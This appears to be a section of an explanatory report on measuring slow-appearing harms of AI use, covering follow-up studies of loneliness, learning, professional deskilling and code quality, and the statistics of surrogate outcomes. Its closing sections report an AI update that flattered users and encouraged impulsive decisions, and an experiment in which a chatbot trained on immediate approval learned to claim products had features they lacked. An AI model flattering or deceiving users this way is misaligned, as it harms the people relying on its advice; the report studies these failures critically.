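Storing every conversation for ten years would endanger users' privacy. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, affairs and suicidal thoughts. Stored conversations can leak, a court can demand them, and a company in financial trouble may find other uses for them. European data-protection law also limits how long companies may keep personal data, and it takes precedence over Article 19 of the EU AI Act. Flux Point Studios therefore advises companies to log no more than the Act requires and to replace names with codes where possible.

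One option is to record only dates, versions, hours of use and broad purposes, which take little space and reveal far less than the conversations themselves. These records would be enough to compare versions, but nobody could search them later for a kind of reply that turned out to be harmful.

Another option is to have a trusted third party link usage records to health records. The AI company and a health authority each send it a list of names with code numbers. The third party matches the names and gives each matched person a new study number. The company and the health authority then send researchers usage summaries and diagnoses labeled only with the study numbers. This keeps names from the researchers, and diagnoses and conversations from the third party. The method works for summaries but much less well for full conversations, which often identify the people who wrote them. It also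 requires the company to know who its users are, but many accounts have only an email address.

Researchers can also recruit a panel of volunteers who agree to share their conversations and answer questions about their lives for several years. The three-year study in the previous section needed about 590 people per group for a common outcome, a realistic size for a panel, but 64,000 per group for an outcome a hundred times rarer. Panels are therefore suitable for studying loneliness and weakened skills, but linked records are better for rare illnesses. The people with the most troubling conversations may be the least willing to join a panel, and a panel of users leaves out everyone whose exposure is ambient.

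Parikh and colleagues want governments to require companies to share data with researchers through channels that protect privacy, and to set up exposure registries. They note that in drug and pollution research, compulsory reporting gives scientists independent access to data, whereas AI companies control the data that others need to study their products.

### Cases without a denominator

Incident databases seem to offer a way around all this, since they start from the harm. The AI Incident Database, which volunteers compile from news reports, held about 1,200 incidents in October 2025. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, reports that incidents rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. That figure says little about danger, because

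reported incidents = amount of use × harm per unit of use × share of harms reported

If use doubled, reports rose by half and the share of incidents reported stayed the same, the harm per unit of use fell by a quarter. If journalists instead became twice as likely to cover an incident, it fell by more than 60%. An editor of the database told Booth that the rise partly reflects closer media attention. More than a third of incidents since 2023 involved an unknown AI developer, so no one can trace them to a version.

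Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, accept that these databases cannot yield exact rates and aim for a rougher judgment. They sort each type of harm into one of six phases:

1. No evidenced occurrence: nobody has reported a case.
2. Rare occurrence: cases are sporadic.
3. Rapid expansion, unmitigated: cases grow faster than use.
4. Endemic, unmitigated: the rate is high and steady.
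5. Endemic, mitigated: cases continue, but at a lower rate and with less severe results.
6. Rare, mitigated: controls work and cases are few.

A harm with a long latency would remain in phase one for its first years, no matter how many people it would eventually affect. Abraham and colleagues warn that a lack of evidence in this phase does not show that there is no harm.

Abraham and colleagues tested the approach on self-driving cars because California, unlike other fields, requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. They assigned phases to each month from 2019 to early 2025, once using the news-based database and once using the official collision reports. The two sets of phases agreed in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance. The correlation between the monthly counts was only 0.12, and allowing for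 a reporting lag of up to six months did not improve the match significantly.

Some of that mismatch arises because the database contained a few incidents outside California and others involving Teslas under human supervision, and because newspapers ignore most minor collisions. Even so, anyone relying on the news reports would have learned almost nothing about the official record. The number of incidents in the database stayed flat while incidents per million miles appeared to fall, but the decline was small enough to be due to chance.

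Abraham and colleagues conclude that a panel of experts should assign the phases, with the statistics as one input. To show that this can work, they used the database and their own knowledge of the industry to identify the robotaxi company Cruise's arrival in California in 2022 and its exit in 2023 as turning points. This is weak support, since they already knew the history. There is no official count of deepfake use, so they substituted the number of people who had bookmarked popular deepfake software on a code-sharing site, which is a poor proxy for the number of deepfakes made.

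An accurate count of current use is still the wrong denominator for a delayed harm, because new users dilute the rate, as they did in sequential testing. If the number of people who start using a companion app doubles every six months and the harm takes exactly two years to appear, dividing this month's cases by this month's new users makes the app look sixteen times safer than it is. Grouping users by start date avoids this error but requires a record of when each person started.

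## What have follow-up studies of AI use found so far?

Despite these measurement problems, researchers have followed AI users for weeks or months, and in a few cases for more than a year. Many report effects in *standard deviations* (SD), a measure of how much people differ. An effect of 0.1 SD moves an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th, and 0.3 SD to about the 62nd.

### Loneliness and dependence within a month

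People often feel less lonely just after talking to a chatbot. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2026) found this momentary relief throughout a week of use, and in one comparison only talking to another person helped as much. It is harder to establish whether the relief lasts. Trials of three or four weeks have mostly found no lasting increase or decrease in loneliness.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people to chat with a companion chatbot or play word games for at least ten minutes a day. The study found no significant effect on social health or relationships after 21 days. But a simple comparison of two groups of about 90 has only about an even chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations takes about 1,600 people per group, or somewhat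 fewer if researchers also measure everyone beforehand.

OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran a larger trial, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They divided 981 people into nine groups for 28 days, one for each combination of three kinds of chatbot (text, neutral voice and engaging voice) and three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal and open-ended). Another version of the paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports that the assigned conditions had no significant effect on loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence or problematic use.

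Participants who used the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. This often-quoted result does not come from the randomisation, because participants chose how much to use the chatbot. Loneliness may therefore have led to heavy use. All nine groups had a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether having one is better or worse than not having one.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomised the chatbot's warmth instead. They adjusted a model's internal calculations to produce five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, claimed feelings and tried to build a relationship. They assigned 2,028 British adults to each talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% completed the trial. A separate group of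 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later.

At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Attachment grew over the month, with people reporting more sadness at the end of each week's conversations. This sadness rose faster with the warm versions, although most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. People who had used a warm version were also about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A single conversation had no such effect a month later, so a one-session test would have missed it. Many of these effects peaked at moderate warmth rather than at the highest level.

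Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, a pattern they treat as a possible sign of dependence, though it is far from a clinical disorder. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who got a warm version of the AI instead of a cold one.

Warmth had no detectable effect on emotional or social health after four weeks. This null result is more informative than the one from the companion trial because the sample was large enough to rule out differences much larger than 0.1 SD. Participants who discussed personal and emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 SD. Kirk and colleagues suspect that the emotional-topics group missed a benefit rather than being directly harmed, since it did no worse than people who had talked to the AI only once. That comparison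 is weaker, however, because participants were not randomly assigned to have one conversation or a month of them.

Flattery may have a quicker effect than warmth. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran a three-week study with a representative sample of Americans, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They found that people who talked to an AI that tended to agree with them became less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, and nearly as likely to seek personal advice from the AI as from close friends and family.

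### Taking AI away

All of these trials gave people a chatbot. As more people use chatbots already, it becomes easier to test what happens when they stop. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They assigned some to give up AI assistants for fourteen days and the rest for one day, and a browser extension blocked more than thirty services. Most participants (84%) used ChatGPT mainly for productivity rather than for company.

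Two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations compared with the control group. Participants saw more people in person, and the difference between the groups in time spent socialising grew over the two weeks. Some said they had asked relatives for recipes or talked ideas over with colleagues instead of asking a chatbot. Mood, general well-being and hours of work did not change significantly.

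Two weeks after everyone was free to use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 SD. It is tempting to conclude that the benefit had grown, but the two estimates are too imprecise for that. Their p-values imply 95% intervals of roughly 0.01 to 0.19 and 0.03 to 0.30. The treatment group also reported using AI less than the control group at that point, so the lasting difference may reflect continued abstinence and not an after-effect of the break. (Among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the two groups' use did not differ significantly.)

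One result does look delayed. Zhao and colleagues found no significant difference in feelings of competence or control over life at the end of the two weeks, but at the follow-up the treatment group felt more competent and more in control, by 0.18 SD on each measure. A study that ended at two weeks would have missed this. The difference could also be due to chance, because there were several outcomes and the sample was smaller.

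By the end of the two weeks, 14% of the treatment group and 26% of the control group had dropped out, and only 442 of the original 625 participants answered the later survey. Correcting for the uneven dropout at two weeks gave similar estimates, but no correction can account for unmeasured reasons for leaving. Participants also knew which group they were in. Those who gave up AI for the two weeks could earn $80, compared with $5.71 in the control group, and some may have made a point of seeing friends. Everyone in the study had agreed in advance to stop using AI for $40 a week, so the study excluded the people most attached to it.

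The break helped people more if they had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but the benefit didn't vary with hours of daily use. Harm that accumulates over years could produce this pattern, but so could differences between people who signed up early and those who signed up late. The main finding concerns an effect with almost no delay, in which an assistant replaces conversations while people use it and those conversations resume when they stop.

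### Loneliness and dependence after a year

Three studies have followed people for about a year, and only one began as an experiment. In 2024, its researchers assigned 89 people to use a chatbot for social and emotional purposes for at least ten minutes a day over five weeks, while another 60 carried on as usual. A year later, Suh, Hadley and Saha surveyed 114 of the 149 again and found no significant differences between the two groups in loneliness, dependence, problematic use or attitudes to AI (*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, 2026).

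This is weak evidence of safety. With 69 people in one group and 45 in the other, even a difference of about 0.4 SD was not significant after Suh and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. Before that correction, the group assigned to the chatbot was significantly lonelier. Both groups could also use any AI for the whole year, which would dilute any effect of the original five weeks. The people who dropped out were more impulsive and more likely to have had a mental-health condition (74%, compared with 47% of those who stayed), so the study lost many of the people most likely to come to harm.

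People's motives for using AI predicted more than the assignment did. Those who turned to AI for company or escape in 2024 scored about half a point higher on a five-point scale of problematic use in 2025. Serious problems were rare, with only seven of the 114 participants scoring above the midpoint of the scale. Suh and colleagues measured problematic use only at the end, so they cannot tell whether it developed during the year or was already there.

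In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app that offers conversations with invented personalities, and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. Heavy use at the start did not directly predict lower well-being a year later, but it did predict continued heavy use, which was associated with less time spent with other people and lower well-being. These indirect links were tiny, about 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations.

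The direction of those links is also uncertain, because Zhang and colleagues measured later use, time with other people and later well-being in the same survey. A bad year could leave someone with fewer friends and more time for a chatbot. Another problem is that 63% of participants dropped out. Many of them had left the survey platform, but heavy users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return. The team corrected for the differences it could measure. It had no access to records of changes to Character.AI, so it could not tell whether the app had become better or worse for its users during the year.

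Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in four countries every four months for a year. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, 2,149 people answered at least one survey and 979 answered all four. People who felt more isolated tended to use chatbots more for company four months later, and people who used them more for company tended to feel more isolated four months later. But the second link appeared only on a single question about emotional isolation. Chatbot use did not predict a decline on a broader, more stable measure of social connection, and Folk and Dunn urge caution.

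AI use therefore seems unlikely to have a large average effect on adults' loneliness within a year, though a small effect remains quite possible. Averages could also hide serious harm to a few people, who might well be among those who dropped out of the studies.

### Learning

Experiments on learning have an advantage over those on loneliness, because researchers can take the AI away and test what people learned. The learning experiments have had opposite results, partly because "using AI" can mean getting an answer or getting a hint.

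*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a trial in which about 1,000 Turkish high-school pupils practised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions. As Ramirez (2026) recounts, pupils who had practised with a plain version of GPT-4 scored 17% lower in an exam without it than pupils who had never had it. A version designed as a tutor produced no such decline. Each exam came straight after the practice, so the trial shows that pupils who used the plain version learned less that day, but not whether they later caught up or fell further behind.

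In *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026), Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues tested pupils after a delay. The most encouraging result came when the AI tutor was part of a programme that required pupils to master each exercise, but even those gains were only marginally significant.

University trials of AI have produced conflicting results. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) lists a randomised trial of AI tutoring, *The effects of course-integrated AI tutoring on student performance and engagement* (Liu and colleagues, 2026), among the major studies that found harm to learning.

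Li and colleagues found the reverse in their own trial of 7,200 students in 55 classes. Instructors designed their own AI tools, such as simulated clients for students to interview or coaches that asked questions, and classes were randomly assigned to get them immediately or a term later. Supervised exam scores rose by 0.26 SD in the class-level analysis and 0.32 SD in the student-level analysis. Both estimates are imprecise, with intervals from almost zero to more than 0.5 SD.

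Li and colleagues attribute the result to the instructors' knowledge of their own students. That is plausible, but the trial did not compare instructor-designed tools with centrally designed ones, and it was too small to distinguish the effects of different kinds of tool. Students in the control classes could still use ordinary chatbots, so the result shows what a purpose-built tool adds to students' usual habits, not whether those habits are harmful. The team also excluded ten sets of results because students might have been able to use AI in the exams. It had not planned this exclusion in advance, though including those exams would have made the scores hard to interpret.

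The design also ruled out a long follow-up, because every instructor in the control group chose to introduce AI the following term, leaving no comparison group.

*Teaching with Gemini* (Google and Fab AI, 2026) reports a gain of 0.26 standard deviations in mathematics from Google's trial in Sierra Leone. The trial covered 1,763 pupils in 48 classes, and half of the classes used the Gemini tutor in about half of their lessons for eight weeks. Teachers set the goals, pupils worked in pairs, and the class discussed the results. An outside company wrote and ran the tests. According to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, 1,637 pupils took the final round of tests, and 1,423 had complete results.

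Google and Fab AI equate the gain with more than a year of typical progress in poorer countries. That comparison reflects pupils' usually slow progress there as much as the tutor's effect. Pupils who were already good at mathematics gained the most. By the trial's estimates, a pupil one SD below average gained only about 0.06 SD. The final test came when the lessons ended, so nobody knows how much of the gain lasted. Google also replaced the model with a newer one after six weeks, which matches real use but makes the result hard to attribute to either version.

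*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) is the longest study of learning, but it is not randomised. It used 30 months of records on 26,811 Chinese pupils aged roughly 12 to 18 to compare those who started using AI earlier with those who started later or not at all. AI raised homework scores by 18% and cut homework time by 30%, but within six months, scores in monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%.

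Scores on the high-school and college entrance exams fell by 18% and 24%, and the full loss appeared only after about two years. The other studies of learning were too short to show such a pattern. A one-term study would have found harm here, but could have underestimated the effect on the exams that matter most to pupils. The delay makes sense if each piece of homework that a pupil hands to a chatbot leaves another gap in what they know, and the entrance exams test years of work.

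Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Study finds AI boosted homework scores 18%—then tanked exam results 20%* that about 80% of AI users accounted for the drop in exam results. These pupils completed their homework accurately and very quickly, which suggests that AI had done it for them. Exam results fell little among users who spent as long on homework as other pupils.

The study's main weakness is that pupils chose when to start using AI. Losing interest in school could lead a pupil both to take up AI and to do worse in exams. The two-year figure also depends on the earliest adopters, who may differ from later ones. Still, the study followed the same pupils for far longer than any of the trials did, using results from exams they took without AI.

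### Professional skill

The best-known evidence on professionals comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI software can highlight possible adenomas on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

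Before their centres introduced AI software, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, when the same centres examined patients without the software, they found one in 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were very experienced, so beginners' mistakes cannot explain the drop. MIT News cites the study as an example of an "AI dependency paradox", in which help improves people's work while they have it but weakens what they can do alone.

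Other explanations are possible, because the patients before and after were different people and the centres became much busier. They performed 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI, and a hurried doctor may miss more. Doctors who used AI in the second period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still less than they had found without it in the first. Either the loss of skill outweighed the software's help, or something else had changed, such as the mix of patients. The study also stopped after three months, so it cannot show whether skill would have kept falling, levelled off or returned after some practice without AI.

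There is also limited evidence that AI use can weaken other kinds of judgment. MIT News describes an experiment in which 67 people judged news headlines and images over four weeks. They were 21% more accurate with an AI's help but got worse at spotting false news on their own. In a year-long study of cancer specialists cited by Suh and colleagues, Ehsan and colleagues found that early improvements in performance could hide a gradual loss of expertise and independent judgment. The study's length makes it valuable, but it covers only one profession and does not repeat the colonoscopy comparison.

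A four-month MIT study compared people who wrote essays with a language model to people who wrote alone. According to a Carnegie Mellon University summary, those who used the model showed weaker connections between brain regions and wrote worse. Only 18 of the original 54 participants took part in the last session. An easier task would also be expected to produce less brain activity, whether or not any lasting harm follows.

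### Code

Delayed harm should be easier to track in software projects than in people, because the projects keep dated histories. So far, researchers have mostly used these histories to look for signs of poor quality rather than the damage it causes later.

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared public projects that adopted the AI coding tool Cursor with similar projects that did not. The adopters wrote code much faster at first, but the gain faded. Code complexity and the number of warnings from automated quality checks both rose and stayed higher. The researchers concluded that these accumulated problems were slowing later work.

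This problem is also delayed, but it differs from the theft of customer records in the first section because a warning only marks code that might be faulty, and most such code never hurts anyone. To measure the harm, researchers would have to identify which lines an AI wrote, track the vulnerabilities in them until someone fixed or exploited them, and do the same for human-written code of the same age. The projects that adopted Cursor may have been about to grow quickly anyway, and fast-growing projects tend to collect warnings whether a person or an AI writes the code.

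### How long the comparisons lasted

Suh and colleagues followed up with their participants after a year, but had told the two groups to use AI differently for only five weeks. The table therefore lists how long researchers controlled participants' AI use separately from the time until the last measurement.

| Study | Outcome | Controlled difference in AI use | Start to last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
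| Guingrich and Graziano | Social health | 3 weeks | 3 weeks |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Satisfaction with social life | 3 weeks | 3 weeks |
| Fang and colleagues | Loneliness, dependence | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Kirk and colleagues | Attachment, mental health | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Zhao and colleagues | Loneliness | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Folk and Dunn | Loneliness | None | 12 months |
| Zhang and colleagues | Well-being | None | 12 months |
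| Suh and colleagues | Problematic use, loneliness | 5 weeks | About 13 months |
| Bastani and colleagues | Mathematics | Four sessions | Same day as each session |
| Google and Fab AI | Mathematics | 8 weeks | About 9 weeks |
| Li and colleagues | Exam scores | One term | One term |
| Strömberg and colleagues | Exam scores | None | About 2 years |
| Budzyń and colleagues | Detection of adenomas | None | 3 months |

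No trial in the table kept its groups apart for longer than a term. If a harm takes two years to appear on average and the delays are exponentially distributed, about 4% of cases would appear within four weeks, 39% within a year and 63% within two years. If the harm takes at least six months to form, all the controlled comparisons ended too early to detect it.

These studies therefore leave open whether AI causes several of the harms people fear most. One is permanent loss of skill, which researchers could detect only by testing people long after they stopped using AI. Another is harm to professionals who train with AI from the start, since the doctors in the Polish study had learned their work without it. The loneliness studies covered only adults, so they do not show whether growing up with a companion chatbot affects children, who may learn from it what to expect of friends. The studies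 also did not follow companion users for long enough to show whether the attachment that forms in a month becomes lasting dependence or wears off.

These studies don't count the break-ins that later result from vulnerabilities in AI-written code. They also contain almost no evidence beyond three months on people who never use AI but are affected by it, such as the patients of a doctor who relies on it.

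## Can an early sign stand in for the later harm?

Most of these follow-up studies ended before a slow harm could have appeared. A developer that cannot wait years may instead measure something that changes sooner and usually goes with the harm. Researchers call this early measurement a *surrogate outcome*. Cancer researchers, for example, often measure whether a treatment shrinks tumours, because it takes longer to learn whether it extends patients' lives. A school could test pupils' unaided writing after a month instead of waiting for their final exams.

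### Prentice's criterion

The statistician Ross Prentice set the classic standard in 1989. As *Informed decision‐making* explains, he wanted a surrogate for which a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. His main criterion is

P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S)

where Y is the late outcome, S is the surrogate and W is the treatment that a person received. Once researchers know someone's surrogate result, learning which treatment the person had should not change their prediction of the late outcome. In the school example, pupils with the same mark for unaided writing should do equally well in the final exam whether or not they used an AI tutor. If the tutor's users do worse, it has harmed them in some way that the writing test missed.

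The surrogate must also predict the outcome, but prediction alone is not enough. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls Prentice's standard very high and probably unrealistic, because the surrogate has to account for everything the treatment does to the outcome. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* points out that a surrogate can also meet the standard for one treatment and fail it for another. Researchers can check the standard only when they have late outcomes for people with and without the treatment. For a new treatment, they have to assume the surrogate meets it.

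### The heartbeat drugs

People who have had a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly if they also have frequent irregular heartbeats. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed those beats, and doctors hoped they would also prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), the researchers first gave 2,309 patients one of three drugs, then randomly assigned the 1,727 whose irregular beats had subsided to a drug or a placebo. Everyone who went on to take a drug had therefore already improved on the early sign.

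Journal Watch (1991) reported that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The researchers had already stopped giving both drugs.

The drugs tested in *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991) were supposed to prevent deaths from irregular heartbeats. The full results show that they raised these deaths from 16 on placebo to 43. But fainting, heart failure and non-fatal heart attacks were no more common on the drugs than on placebo, so investigators who had watched for these milder problems as another early sign would have had no reason to stop. The trial did not explain how the drugs caused the deaths.

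### The surrogate paradox

Statisticians call it the *surrogate paradox* when a treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. One cause is that the treatment also does harm in a way that doesn't involve the surrogate. But the paradox can occur even if the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate.

Suppose a company tests a new version of a companion chatbot on 1,000 people and gives the old version to another 1,000. The early sign is whether users feel less lonely after a month, and the later harm is depression after a year. In each group, 300 people are vulnerable and will become depressed unless the chatbot relieves their loneliness. The other 700 will not become depressed either way, and the company can't tell who is vulnerable.

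| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable users who feel less lonely | 270 of 300 | 210 of 300 |
| Other users who feel less lonely | 70 of 700 | 630 of 700 |
| All users who feel less lonely | 340 of 1,000 | 840 of 1,000 |
| Users depressed after a year | 30 | 90 |

The new version looks far better after a month. With either version, nobody who feels less lonely becomes depressed, so the early sign predicts the outcome. But depression triples with the new version, because it helps people who were never at risk and helps fewer of those who were. The early sign fails Prentice's criterion because, among users who do not feel less lonely, 4.5% become depressed with the old version and 56% with the new one. The company can calculate those figures only after a year.

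In *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2016) reproduce a similar example about heart drugs that Chen, Geng and Jia built in 2007. They also derive a test for ruling out the paradox when the whole effect passes through a yes-or-no surrogate. The test requires knowing how much a good early sign improves the late outcome on average, not merely that it helps. In the chatbot example, that improvement would have to exceed 50 percentage points, the sum of the 16% of new-version users who do not feel less lonely and the 34% of old-version users who feel less lonely and stay well. The actual improvement is 30 points, so the company could not rule out harm. By the same method, the new version might have added as many as 20 cases of depression per 100 users.

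A developer worried about harm can rely on weaker conditions than Prentice's criterion. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule out the surrogate paradox. A better surrogate must go with a better outcome, the treatment must not worsen the surrogate at any level, and people with the same surrogate result must do at least as well with the treatment as without it. The last condition allows a treatment to do more good than the surrogate suggests, but not more harm, and checking it still requires data on late outcomes.

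Even a completed trial leaves some doubt, because nobody can observe how the same person would have fared both with and without the treatment. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cautious method. It considers a wide range of ways in which results with and without treatment could be related, and gives the surrogate the weight that performs best in the worst case. If the data are compatible with the surrogate improving in people whom the treatment harms, the weight shrinks towards zero, which means ignoring the surrogate. The method therefore sometimes discards a surrogate that would have predicted well.

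### Combining several early signs

A single measurement is easy to improve without improving what it stands for. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, therefore combine several. They start with older data in which researchers recorded both the early measurements and the late outcome, and learn to predict the second from the first:

index = E[Y | S, X]

S is now the whole set of early measurements, and X is what researchers knew about each person beforehand. The researchers then run a new experiment, take the early measurements and calculate the index for each participant. They estimate the late effect as the difference in the average index between the treated and untreated groups.

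Suppose older school records show that each extra point on an unaided test predicts 0.5 more points on the final exam, and each extra hour of weekly practice predicts 2 more. A new AI tutor raises test scores by 2 points but cuts practice by an hour a week. The higher test scores predict a gain of 1 point on the final exam, but the lost practice predicts a loss of 2, so the estimated net effect is a loss of 1 point.

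The method needs three assumptions. First, nothing distorts the comparison in the new experiment, which random assignment ensures. Second, all the early measurements, taken together, satisfy Prentice's criterion. Third, the early measurements predict the late outcome in the new experiment just as they did in the older data, an assumption called *comparability*.

A new AI model that affects people through a new pathway can violate the second and third assumptions, even in a perfectly randomised experiment. Athey and colleagues give the example of advertising. If the older data come from informative advertisements, people who click are often interested in the product, so clicks predict sales. Clickbait attracts clicks from people with no interest in buying, so an index based on clicks would predict too many sales. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website to the index would reduce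 the error.

Homework marks may have failed in the same way. Before chatbots, pupils who did well on homework usually understood the material. In the Chinese study by Strömberg and colleagues, homework scores rose with AI while exam scores fell. A school that relied on homework scores as its early sign would have concluded that AI was helping.

### How well the index has predicted

Athey and colleagues tested their index on a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside County, researchers had randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a comparison group, then followed them for nine years. The programme raised average employment over those 36 quarters by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues set the later Riverside results aside, built the index from data on 13,725 people in three other places, and checked how early it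 could have accurately estimated the nine-year effect.

| Quarters of early data | Average effect so far (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

After six quarters, the index predicted the nine-year average effect almost exactly, while the average effect observed so far was nearly double the true figure. However, the nine-year average includes the early quarters, when the programme's effect was large before it faded. The index therefore only had to predict how a visible effect would decline, not an effect that had not started.

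The result also depends heavily on the assumptions. Without Prentice's criterion, six quarters of data would be compatible with any effect from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise. The comparability assumption failed a direct test, since people in Riverside worked slightly less in the long run than people elsewhere with the same early record. The index may still have worked because a gap that affects treated and untreated people equally cancels out when researchers compare them.

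Technology companies have run more tests, over shorter periods. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared a surrogate index's predictions from 14 days of Netflix data with results after 63 days. The two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. However, a rule that never found an effect would have agreed about 79% of the time, because that share of the 63-day results showed no significant effect. More usefully, the index never recommended a change that proved significantly harmful at 63 days, though it missed about a third of the beneficial ones.

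Reversals do happen over longer periods. In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms, most of whom considered reversals rare. One reversal occurred at Facebook, which had switched off some of its quality filters, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month those users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active.

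The workshop's experts generally agreed that an index works only for the kind of change it was built on. One participant described how a team could exploit such an index. If users who return on day seven tend to stay for months, the team can send everyone a notification every seven days. The index rises, but the users have no better reason to stay. Companies also tend to end obviously bad experiments early, so they have less evidence on how well an index predicts harm than on how well it predicts benefit. The outcomes in this research are mostly activity and revenue, so a user who becomes dependent on a product would count as a success.

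### Approval as a surrogate

AI developers use surrogates in training as well as in testing. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people rate a model's responses, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. When people rate advice at the end of a conversation, they have not yet acted on it.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

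Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update because of users' positive response. It later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was poorly suited to finding the problem because it also relied on thumbs-up ratings, along with users' preferences and usage. If people like flattery, a model trained to win their approval will also do well in a test that measures approval. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

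OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The flattery was visible within days, so it was not itself a delayed harm. OpenAI did not say in its account whether bad advice from those days hurt anyone later. A model that got the same approval with fewer obvious compliments might have stayed in use much longer.

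### Rating the outcome instead of the advice

In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to fix the rating itself by asking for it after the consequences are known. Waiting for real consequences would be slow and might expose people to harm, so a second AI model simulates them.

In Liang and colleagues' main experiment, a chatbot advises a shopper who wants a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the features of three products, but the shopper has to ask about them. A larger language model plays the shopper, decides what to buy and rates the chatbot. In ordinary training, it gives the rating straight after the conversation. In hindsight training, it is told whether the purchase had the feature before it gives the rating. The researchers scored the real benefit as −1 for a product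 without the feature, 0 for buying nothing and up to 1 for a suitable product, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable one.

With ordinary training, satisfaction rose while the real benefit fell below zero, because the chatbot learned to claim products had features they lacked. With hindsight training, both satisfaction and benefit rose. Liang and colleagues then asked 200 people to shop with one of the two chatbots.

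| Average result | Ordinary training | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted buying | 64% | 23% |

The ratings before the outcome were almost identical, so a company comparing the chatbots on immediate approval would have had no reason to prefer the honest one.

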